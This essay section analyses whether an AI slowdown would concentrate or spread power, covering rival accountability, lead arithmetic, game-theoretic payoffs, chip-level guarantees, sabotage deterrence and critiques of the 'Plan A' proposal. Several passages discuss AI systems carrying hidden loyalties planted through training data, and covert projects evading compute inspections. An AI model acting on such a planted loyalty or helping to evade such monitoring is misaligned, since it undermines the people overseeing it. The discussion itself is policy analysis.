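A slowdown can also come to need more enforcement over time, even if nobody plans it. States that agree to halt large training runs might start inspecting smaller data centres in the third year and monitoring researchers in the tenth. The treaty could rule this out by listing places and activities that inspectors may never examine, such as home computers and scientists' private messages. Its members would then have to accept that the halt would end once inspectors could no longer enforce it within those limits.

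## Would a slowdown hand the lead to less accountable actors?

A weakly enforced slowdown binds only those who accept it or whose own government can make them comply. Everyone else can continue, and one of them may take the lead. That would worsen the distribution of power if the new leader answered to fewer people than the old one, which is likely in some cases but not all.

### What each possible winner answers to

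A few American companies lead AI development today. Courts, legislators, customers and the press can all put pressure on them, but their internal checks are weaker than they look. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff had more power than the board, but they will lose that power if AI takes over their work.

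China is the rival people usually have in mind. Its Communist Party faces no contested national election and controls the courts, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. American voters have just taken Congress from the president's party. If the test is whether anyone can remove the people in charge, the United States is clearly more accountable.

The comparison is harder for people outside the United States and China. They may care more about whether they can use AI without somebody's permission. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a hospital in Kenya can run a copy that nobody can switch off. The strongest American models are closed, and in June a US government order cut off every foreign user of two of them. A Chinese lead could therefore leave some countries more independent, as long as Chinese companies kept publishing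 their weights. But the Chinese Communist Party could stop them at any time, and a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist the country's intelligence services.

A less careful company is not necessarily less accountable. Suppose Anthropic slowed down and Meta overtook it. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him, whereas a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its board. This difference matters, but both companies face the same courts, legislatures and reporters. A shift in the lead between companies in the same country probably matters much less than a shift between countries, unless the new leading company is so close to the president that the government stops enforcing the law against it.

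A military programme could take the lead if a slowdown exempted national security. The American armed forces answer to the president and Congress, but secrecy weakens congressional oversight. For the most sensitive programmes, the law lets the defence secretary inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Vice President Harry Truman learned the full details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president in 1945. A secret programme also has no customers to lose and is already close to the weapons a coup would need. A slowdown that moved the best AI from companies to the military would almost certainly put it under less accountable control.

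A covert project answers only to whoever funds it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a programme with tens of thousands of employees, which Russia admitted to only in 1992. The United States had already given up its own offensive programme, so the Soviet Union took the lead by cheating. That lead did not give it lasting control over anyone, partly because biological weapons are poorly suited to conquest, but advanced AI might be much better suited to it.

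### How long a lead would last

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap, measured with an index that combines many benchmarks, had ranged from four to 14 months. A few months earlier, Epoch had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones.

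Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese by then, so the two gaps should be about the same size. But one estimate is more than twice the other, which shows how much they depend on the method. Both estimates also cover a period that ended before Mythos and compare only models that outsiders can test. If American developers keep their best models private for longer than Chinese developers do, the true gap is wider.

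Other measures give very different results. When Anthropic tested whether other models could write the same attack code as Fable 5, a Chinese model did, so there was no gap on that narrow task. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

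If the leader is G months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its old speed while the rival keeps its own pace, the lead will last roughly G ÷ (1 − f) months.

| Lead at the start | Leader stops | Leader goes at half speed | Leader goes at four-fifths speed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 35 months |
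| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 70 months |

With a seven-month lead, American developers could stop for seven months or go at half speed for 14 before losing it. To stay ahead for 39 months, which is how long the EU's AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force, they could slow down by only about 18%.

A leading country can delay its frontier AI development by the length of its lead before its rival catches up. A seven-month lead allows seven months of delay in total, however the country spreads them out. That is long enough to test a model properly or set up a reporting system, but seldom long enough to pass a major law.

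The rival might take longer to catch up than the table suggests. A follower has less to copy as it gets closer, and American companies have about nine times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, by Parrack's estimate. A rival that caught up after seven months might therefore stay level for a while instead of taking the lead. But a rival that had just automated its own research could catch up much faster than it ever had.

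### When each side would rather wait

Both sides in a race might prefer to slow down. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your own country wins the race, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. He doesn't assign values to the worlds where humanity survives, but he assumes you would prefer one led by your own country to a shared one, and a shared one to one led by the rival.

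Suppose, using invented values, that a world led by your country is worth 100, a shared one 60, one led by the rival 20, and extinction 0. If neither country rushes, there is a 90% chance of the shared world, so the expected value is 54. If only your country rushes, there is a 50% chance of the world it leads, so the expected value is 50. If only the rival rushes, there is a 40% chance of the world the rival leads, so the expected value is 8. If both rush and each is equally likely to win, the expected value is the average of 50 and 8, which is 29.

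You do better by matching your rival's choice. If it waits, you get 54 by waiting and 50 by rushing, and if it rushes, you get 29 by rushing and 8 by waiting. If the rival sees its own position the same way, this is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In such a game, neither side has a reason to break a slowdown that the other is keeping.

With these numbers, your country should wait only if it is at least 84% sure that the rival will wait. Carlsmith points out that expectations can be self-fulfilling here, because a country that assumes its rival will rush has a reason to rush, which gives the rival the same reason. Inspections could be enough to prevent a race in such a game, since each side lacks only confidence that the other will wait.

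Now suppose that nobody dies, and that the 50%, 60% and 10% are the chances that the winner will rule both countries permanently. If neither country rushes, each has a 5% chance of becoming that ruler. Permanent rule by the rival is worth nothing to you, and a world where nobody rules permanently is worth 60. The value of permanent rule by your own side can vary.

| What happens | Extinction is the danger | Permanent rule, own side's rule worth 0 | Permanent rule, own side's rule worth 100 |
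|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither rushes | 54 | 54 | 59 |
| Only you rush | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Only the rival rushes | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Both rush | 29 | 27 | 52 |

If permanent rule by your own government is as bad for you as rule by a foreign one, the game is still a stag hunt, but waiting is much safer. It is the better choice even if you think there is only a 12% chance that the rival will wait.

If a country values permanent rule by its own side at 100, it does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 59 if the rival waits, and 52 instead of 24 if the rival rushes. If the rival's payoffs are the same, both rush and get 52, although each would have got 59 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone cannot solve it, because a country would want to rush even if it were certain its rival would wait. There also has to be a penalty for rushing.

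The switch comes when a leader values its own side's permanent rule at about 53. This is slightly less than the value of a world in which nobody rules permanently, because waiting still leaves a 5% chance of being ruled by the rival. Above 135, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the leader would prefer a race to a mutual slowdown.

Extinction is equally bad for everybody, but permanent rule may benefit the ruler. A president who expects to rule could value permanent rule at 100 or more, while most citizens of the same country might value it near zero, so the president and the citizens would be playing different games against the same rival. The more a leader has to answer to citizens, the more likely the country is to be in the stag hunt, where a slowdown can hold. This is a reason to worry about rivals whose leaders answer to nobody, and for democracies to protect their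 own checks on power before they negotiate.

These payoffs assume that each country is a single player with accurate beliefs, which is optimistic. In Carlsmith's example, both countries may think they are the safer one, in which case at least one is mistaken.

### Ways to slow down without losing the lead

A mutual cap is the most direct way to avoid handing over the lead, because nobody loses a lead if everybody slows down equally. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, work out how rival states could come to trust a supervising processor on each AI chip. The processor might only provide evidence of what the chip had done or would do, or it might enforce a set of rules. Enforcement would probably be necessary if the states faced a prisoner's dilemma.

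Neither side would trust a processor the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One of their solutions is to give each chip two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as it believed the two would not conspire. Each bloc could also build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, since it would want that casing to be hard to open.

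Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slipped 100 doctored chips into production, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 doctored chips and almost 100% with 10,000. Sampling would therefore be good at exposing a plot to train a large model in secret, which takes thousands of chips, but it would do little to stop someone from smuggling out a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device might be enough. They would add cameras, staff from each bloc inside the factories, and help from national intelligence agencies. Governments would also have to deal with the powerful chips already made without the extra processor.

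Aarne and Petrie consider balance-of-power guarantees and guarantees of sovereignty as ways to keep relations between states stable. A balance-of-power guarantee could, for example, hold each bloc to an agreed share of the world's training compute, so that neither could pull far ahead. This is the only proposed answer that aims directly at preventing one country from dominating another. But it could also make the present order permanent. The two blocs' shares would be written into the hardware, and a country such as India or Brazil would need both blocs' agreement to get a larger share.

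The balance would apply between governments, not within them. The Party would still control China's share, and an American president could still try to use the American share against Congress. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rules should change only when several approvers agree, and that chips should fall back on a baseline similar to a bill of rights. Such a baseline could also protect citizens, for instance by guaranteeing courts and newspapers a minimum supply of computing power. But governments would write the baseline, and neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious reason to propose such a guarantee.

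Export controls slow the rival without needing its agreement. If American developers went at half speed and controls cut China's pace by a fifth, a seven-month lead would last about 23 months instead of 14. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, its second-best chip, was still the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get a licence for. Chinese companies have ordered few, which he attributes to their efforts to build their own. President Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

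Export controls that work would let the leader slow down without losing its lead, but nothing obliges it to slow down. Bessent argues that keeping the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If American companies kept racing, the gap between them and everyone else would grow. The controls also favour American companies. HeadTopics reports that November's rule on overseas data centres requires licences for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts firms with headquarters in the United States. The exemption may make the rule easier to enforce, but it also makes people in those countries more likely to have to rent computing power from American firms.

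In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting the parts they need. The coalition would also offer to share the benefits of AI, and would keep widening that offer until even its strongest opponents were better off joining. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

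Under this plan, the coalition would have to race until it was far enough ahead to stop safely, and it might not know when that was. If it succeeded, a group of elected governments would hold military power that nobody else could contest, which is concentrated power even if they used it well. Their own voters could remove them, but people elsewhere would have to live with their decisions. The coalition would also be only as democratic as its strongest member, the United States, which would own most of the chips. An American president who escaped the checks at home would also gain the coalition's superiority over the rest of the world. The plan would be much safer if several members had their own advanced AI and could refuse to take part in an operation, though that would make the coalition slower and weaker.

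The threat of sabotage could deter states from racing ahead without an agreement between them or a single state winning the race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to overwhelming AI superiority should expect its rivals to disable its project, first through covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. They argued that each state would hold back because it knew this. Carlsmith mentions a cooperative version in which countries build their data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each can punish the other if a deal breaks down.

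If the threat of attack works, no state gets a monopoly, and there is no world enforcer that could become a tyrant. In the game above, the threat would lower the value of rushing and could turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. But rivals have to be able to see how close a project is, and satellite images don't show improvements in software. A mistaken attack on a data centre could also start a war.

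The threat would also do little for people inside the countries that make it. Only states with capable hackers or missiles could take part, and in each of them a handful of officials would decide in secret when to strike. Governments would have good reason to put their data centres underground and under military control, which would move AI towards the military programmes that are hardest to check. China might attack an American project that threatened China, but it would have little reason to risk a war over an American president buying police robots that would obey any order.

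### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, though not about slowing it down. They held their first dialogue during trade negotiations in September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, citing China's commerce ministry. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the talks are meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

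Bessent leads the American side. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* describes hopes for a common definition of "major risk" and for rules on which incidents a government should report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, the governments could share only what the companies chose to disclose.

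This is much less than a mutual cap, but it could help to build one. Two countries that cannot agree on what counts as a serious incident are unlikely to agree on which training runs a cap would forbid. Regular warnings would also give each side some evidence of whether the other keeps its word.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. This bears more directly on the distribution of power than anything else in the talks, because human soldiers can refuse an order. However, a single loyal commander who approves everything would satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it. To make a coup harder, the agreement would have to require the involvement of many people whom the leader could not easily replace. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge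 of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Xi and Trump disagree about going further. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before they met, the Trump administration issued its rule on overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

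Much also seems to depend on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, quotes Trump telling Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." An understanding of that kind can end when either man leaves power, and neither country's legislature has voted on it.

The two governments scheduled the November round of the dialogue for the 27th, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). It is unclear whether the meeting took place, since neither side appears to have announced a result, a postponement or a cancellation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

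## What would a slowdown designed to spread power look like?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) makes the distribution of power a goal, while most plans for slowing AI treat it as a side effect. The plan is a year-by-year story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and more than a dozen supplements give the details. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions. Other countries act as the authors think they really would, including by cheating.

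Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he most wants to avoid a single giant AI workforce that answers to one person or a few. He and his co-authors put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

### How the plan would work

The plan starts with the supply of new chips. The few companies and factories involved are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. Both governments would order them to sell only to licensed buyers, and each would send inspectors to check. Neither country could then secretly stockpile enough chips to overpower the other, and no company could either.

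The two countries would also look for chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators should be able to trace many of the others through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that this search would find 98.5% of the chips. That would leave little computing power for a covert project, which would answer only to whoever funded it.

Each country would then move its chips into licensed data centres that the other could audit. This would make it hard for a government to sign the deal and then secretly train a military AI in a known data centre. The monitoring equipment isn't ready, but Alexander thinks it could be in one or two years. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at a few billion dollars and says the equipment would add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

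Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would continue to train and sell models, but only up to a ceiling on ability. The US and Chinese governments would raise the ceiling together and by the same amount, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. Anyone in the world could use the resulting models. The shared ceiling should stop a small lead from becoming a huge one when AI automates AI research, and worldwide access should stop developers from keeping the best models to themselves. Under the proposal, governments would also start limiting the gap between internal and public models soon, before any deal with China.

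Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, with no world regulator. The plan aims for several companies in several countries to reach the ceiling, so that nobody has a monopoly. Its figures, which Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, show how far power would shift between countries. The United States' share of the world's AI compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%.

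The most unusual part is "total research transparency". Developers would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, though not their customers' conversations. This mainly guards against hidden loyalties. Kokotajlo gives the example of a president who secretly orders that AI systems obey him in a constitutional crisis. Auditors who reported only to the government would be no protection, because the president could tell them to keep quiet. Publication would also help other companies catch up, since they could read about the leader's methods instead of rediscovering them.

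*total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this openness the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate. But in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors says most training data would stay in a closed database that only AI systems could fully inspect. Outsiders would therefore have a harder time finding a loyalty planted through the data than one written into the training code.

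The plan also limits how fast countries can add chips and robots. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years. Governments would sell permits for the extra chips and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. In the story, the dividend starts at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035.

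The dividend is meant to replace wages, but it can't replace the bargaining power that comes with a job. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have a job. Kokotajlo himself warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The dividend therefore protects people only if they can still vote out a government that stops paying it.

Finally, the authors want progress to be reversible. If the deal collapsed, whoever raced ahead would have far more compute than before the deal began. The authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction", which resembles the threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The United States would put its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy its rival's data centres without attacking its rival's territory. The chips might also need regular permission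 from the rival to keep running.

### Why the plan lasts only about a decade

The proposal does not include a fifty-year halt because the deal is expected to become harder to keep over time. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in less than three years. If a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

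Hidden chips also become more dangerous over time. If China hid 1.5% of its compute and trained a military AI on it, the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That may be optimistic, because if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a project with 1.5% of the leader's compute could match the leader's starting position in just under four years. The authors' estimate is longer partly because they want legal developers to improve AI mainly with more chips, which would leave fewer new methods for a covert project to copy. But publishing all research would make any new methods easy to copy. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on LessWrong, raises the concern that the authors' conclusions about covert projects depend on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much compute they would need.

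Better methods would also eventually force inspectors to look beyond large data centres. Alexander writes that stopping progress on these methods entirely could require measures that seem authoritarian, so the plan is to finish while inspecting large data centres is still enough. This is a sensible way to choose an end date. Many plans for a long pause instead assume that the enforcer will get whatever powers it turns out to need.

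However, the end date isn't firm. Kokotajlo says governments could extend the pause for as long as they needed if nobody had worked out how to make superintelligence safe. They would then have to choose between going ahead anyway and giving inspectors the kind of powers the authors wanted to avoid.

### Who decides, and who can read the messages?

The blogger 1a3orn likes the idea of narrowing the gap between internal and public models but objects to much of the rest of the plan. 1a3orn's *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects, among other things, that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one scene, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. More generally, countries ban whatever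 a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

That arrangement spreads power more widely than one government deciding for everyone, but it gives weak countries little say. Alexander describes the other members as observers who sort of vote but don't really. 1a3orn also doubts that governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would be resolved.

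One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author also argued that openness and mutual deterrence would be an improvement even if governments handled everything else case by case. That may be true for safety, but a country that expects to lose most of the arguments has less reason to join.

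Richard Ngo, who helped improve drafts of the plan, makes a related criticism in his essay *Selective Optimism*. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ngo thinks the story makes it hard to tell what the authors recommend from what they included for realism. The distinction matters for power because the group of countries in the story makes wise decisions, which needs evidence if it is a forecast. If it is only a hope, readers have to ask what the same group would do under worse leaders. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, pointed Ngo to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Ngo would also like a slower handover to AI at the end, and thezvi says the authors would too.

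1a3orn's most serious objection is that the plan would put nearly all AI use in monitored data centres, where governments would be technically able to read the traffic in plain text. By then, people would be using AI to run companies, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that read all that traffic would know almost everything its opponents were doing.

The plan does include some privacy protection, through services that keep no record of what users type. But 1a3orn points out that it limits these services to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Up to 100 million more would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have no such guarantee. If all three allowances were full, only about one chip in a million would offer complete protection. 1a3orn adds that the plan has elaborate ways to stop countries from breaking the compute deal,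 but no comparable way to make them keep their privacy promises.

The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models. Today a medium-sized company can run an open model on its own servers, and people who care about privacy can choose a provider that specialises in it. 1a3orn argues that these options protect even people who never use them, just as widespread encryption stops governments from treating everyone who encrypts a message as a suspect.

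The paper answers that publishing training code lets people check for hidden loyalties better than publishing weights, which are a mass of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. It adds that weights would be easier for criminals and covert projects to misuse. This is a reasonable answer about checking models, but publishing code doesn't help people who need to run a model without permission. For example, a newspaper could read exactly how a company trained its model and still lose access to the model.

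The author who replied to 1a3orn conceded that the plan would still work fairly well without the ban on open weights and with much more of the private service. If so, governments could adopt the deal without two of its most worrying features. A commenter warned that without the ban, terrorists could use open models to create pandemics, so dropping it might require much stronger defences against engineered diseases.

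### Is the government the bigger danger?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A focuses too much on the danger from companies and too little on the danger from governments. In his view, states have been responsible for most of history's worst abuses of power, and the plan would give them tools for repression, including taps on data centre networks and the ability to shut down most training compute. The inspections would catch governments that cheat on the deal, but would do little to stop governments from abusing their own citizens.

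*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accuses him of misrepresenting the plan and argues that the American president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to block a model, as happened to Fable 5 in June. Network taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government can already see. The authors say this would make it harder for a president to bully companies, because everyone could check whether a banned model was more dangerous than its competitors.

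That would improve on the June order, which came with no specific evidence. But a commenter notes that a president who uses emergency powers loses political support and might be blocked in court. A permanent monitoring system would largely spare a president these problems. One of the authors conceded in the comments that the plan involves governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a "genuine downside" for anyone who expects that involvement to go badly.

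The authors also assume that AI companies stay in private hands. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement questions this, because once voters are frightened of AI and angry with the companies, a candidate could promise to take them over, which is easier to explain than a treaty with China. A government that owned every American developer could still publish its research and obey the ceiling, but it would have no domestic competitors.

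Kokotajlo agrees that the plan would not stop every would-be dictator. He told an interviewer that full transparency would not be enough if a president wanted to use AI to seize power. He hopes that honest AI advisers would make voters harder to manipulate and that the dividend would spread economic power. These measures might help before a coup, but they don't give anyone the means to stop one.

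### If the deal breaks down

Davidson sympathises with Plan A but fears that it would make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous, because software would improve slowly while countries built enormous numbers of chips. He compares the chips to dry tinder that people pile up while holding back a fire. Forethought reports the authors' estimate that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

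| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | How long an explosion takes if it would have lasted a year in 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 1 times | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

No legislature, court or rival could respond in 14 hours. By then, more companies and countries would also have enough compute to try. If one of them succeeded in secret, it could gain lasting control over the others within days, and fear of this might tempt each to try first.

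The plan relies on the threat of compute destruction to prevent this. Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's, and both economies would collapse. China would also drop from more than half of America's compute to a tenth, because each country keeps a reserve of chips outside the scheme in proportion to what it owned before the deal. Chinese leaders might prefer racing to retaliating, and American leaders would know that.

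He suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also let machines that no official could overrule take a decision that could ruin most of the world's economy, possibly because of a false alarm.

*Plan A by AI 2040* offers a different reply. The reviewer thinks the danger of an intelligence explosion depends less on its speed than on how well people understand AI when it starts, and ten years of research should improve that understanding. This argument applies better to accidents than to the concentration of power, because if researchers learn how to make AI follow instructions, a government that breaks the deal will find it easier to make AI follow its orders.

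Davidson would rather stop building chips and let software improve slowly, at least at first. Governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. With fewer chips, a cheat could not get ahead as quickly. But better methods are easier for covert projects to steal, and today's chip owners would keep their advantage. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and suspects that the authors aren't either.

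He also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. Shared research and a larger share of the world's chips would bring it close to the United States, and its industrial strength might then let it win a race if the deal failed. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, the worst possible result for the distribution of power. The authors have a good reason to accept some of this risk, because the chance to catch up would be a large part of China's reason to sign.

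### Would anyone sign it?

1a3orn doubts that China feels desperate enough to accept such intrusive inspections. China is perhaps eight months behind in AI but leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. One of the authors replied that whichever country was behind would be keener on a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. That is true, but a deal requires both countries to want it at the same time.

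thezvi collects several other doubts. One commentator, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a permanent second place, which Washington would probably insist on. Kyle Corbitt can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the selling point is that Canada would be easy to attack. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, finds the whole story so implausible that he struggles to know where to begin, because he doesn't share the authors' belief in nearly all-powerful AI.

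thezvi answers that political limits can change quickly in a crisis. Few people in January 2020 expected months of lockdowns and trillions of dollars in emergency payments. But that example should also worry anyone who cares about power, because a government that adopts Plan A during a panic may not pay much attention to the parts that protect its critics. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would give Congress and the courts a chance to argue over the rules before they became part of a treaty.

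### Keeping the controls and dropping the safeguards

A commenter on 1a3orn's essay argues that every plan to slow AI and spread power could be changed slightly to slow AI but leave power with the governments running the plan, and that those governments would always prefer the changed version. They could, for example, adopt Plan A without its privacy guarantees.

One author accepted that the United States and China could start with Plan A and then switch to something more authoritarian, but asked whether that wasn't true of every other plan too. The author said Plan A would at least leave more companies and countries with advanced AI and let more people see how developers train it. The author also said that having several governments share power, some of them real democracies, would be far better than having one dictator.

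This reply is fair as a comparison, but some parts of Plan A would be easier to remove than others. China would notice and object if the United States hid chips or broke the ceiling, because either would threaten China. It would have no such reason to object if the American government read its own citizens' conversations or stopped paying the dividend. Each government needs to see the other's research, but neither needs to show it to the public, so publication is only partly protected. The provisions that protect citizens from their own government therefore depend on ordinary politics.

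Negotiators could reduce this problem by tying the two kinds together. The treaty could require each government to publish research openly before it counted as disclosed to the other. Data-centre equipment could be built to hide private conversations from every country's inspectors, and independent groups in several countries would have to be able to test it. Two governments that both wanted to drop the protections could still do so, but they would have to renegotiate the treaty in public instead of quietly changing a setting.

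### A halt, or tools instead of workers

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a stricter treaty in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's transparency law. It would monitor somewhat smaller runs, ban research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine the inspections, and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until someone could develop superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up America's lead and creates some routes to authoritarianism, though they think the present course creates more.

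The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological dangers. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues against building AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once, because that combination could replace people altogether. Developers could still build powerful tools with one or two of these qualities, such as a program that designs medicines but can't run a company. He would cap training at 10^27 operations and running speed at 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Developers of the riskiest systems would need licenses and would be strictly liable for harm.

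| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build? | Companies in several countries, up to a rising ceiling | Nobody above 10^24 operations | Anyone who stays under the caps and avoids general autonomous AI |
| Who approves? | National regulators, while governments bargain over the ceiling | An international body monitors permitted runs, and nobody can approve larger ones | National regulators, with stricter rules for riskier systems |
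| Who enforces? | Each government at home, with the threat of compute destruction between rivals | Member governments and inspectors, with force as a last resort | Regulators and courts, with chip controls and agreements between states |
| Who has access? | Everyone, but mostly through monitored data centres | Everyone, to existing models that are safe | Everyone, to AI tools |
| What ends it? | A handover to trusted AI around 2040, or a breakdown | A safe way to build superintelligence, or a breakdown | No fixed date, but possibly proof that people can control such AI |

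The designs differ most in whether governments and companies would still need people. Under Plan A, AI would do almost all paid work within about a decade, while the halt treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave most workers with the bargaining power they have now. Aguirre's proposal aims to preserve that power while still allowing new tools, which makes it the most attractive of the three on this point. But under either the treaty or Aguirre's proposal, a limit on general AI alone would not reliably stop a president from replacing soldiers with narrow military systems.

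The proposals also differ in how much monitoring they require. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors look for groups of chips worth roughly half a million dollars and monitor some research, which would affect far more people than checking a few large data centres. Plan A involves fewer sites at first, but governments could learn far more from each one because nearly everybody's AI would run there. Aguirre's high caps would initially affect only the largest developers. As better methods made the caps less effective, regulators would have to lower them or rely on licensing and lawsuits.

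Designs also differ in whether the people who can stop AI must stop using it too. Plan A would let a few powers trigger a shutdown that hurt everyone, including themselves. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says this is much better than letting them cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. A government that must give up its own AI to stop someone else's will probably do so only in an emergency. The halt treaty would also bind the governments enforcing it, as long as its limits cover armies and intelligence agencies. Plan A does so only partly, because national regulators could still refuse a licence to a particular company.

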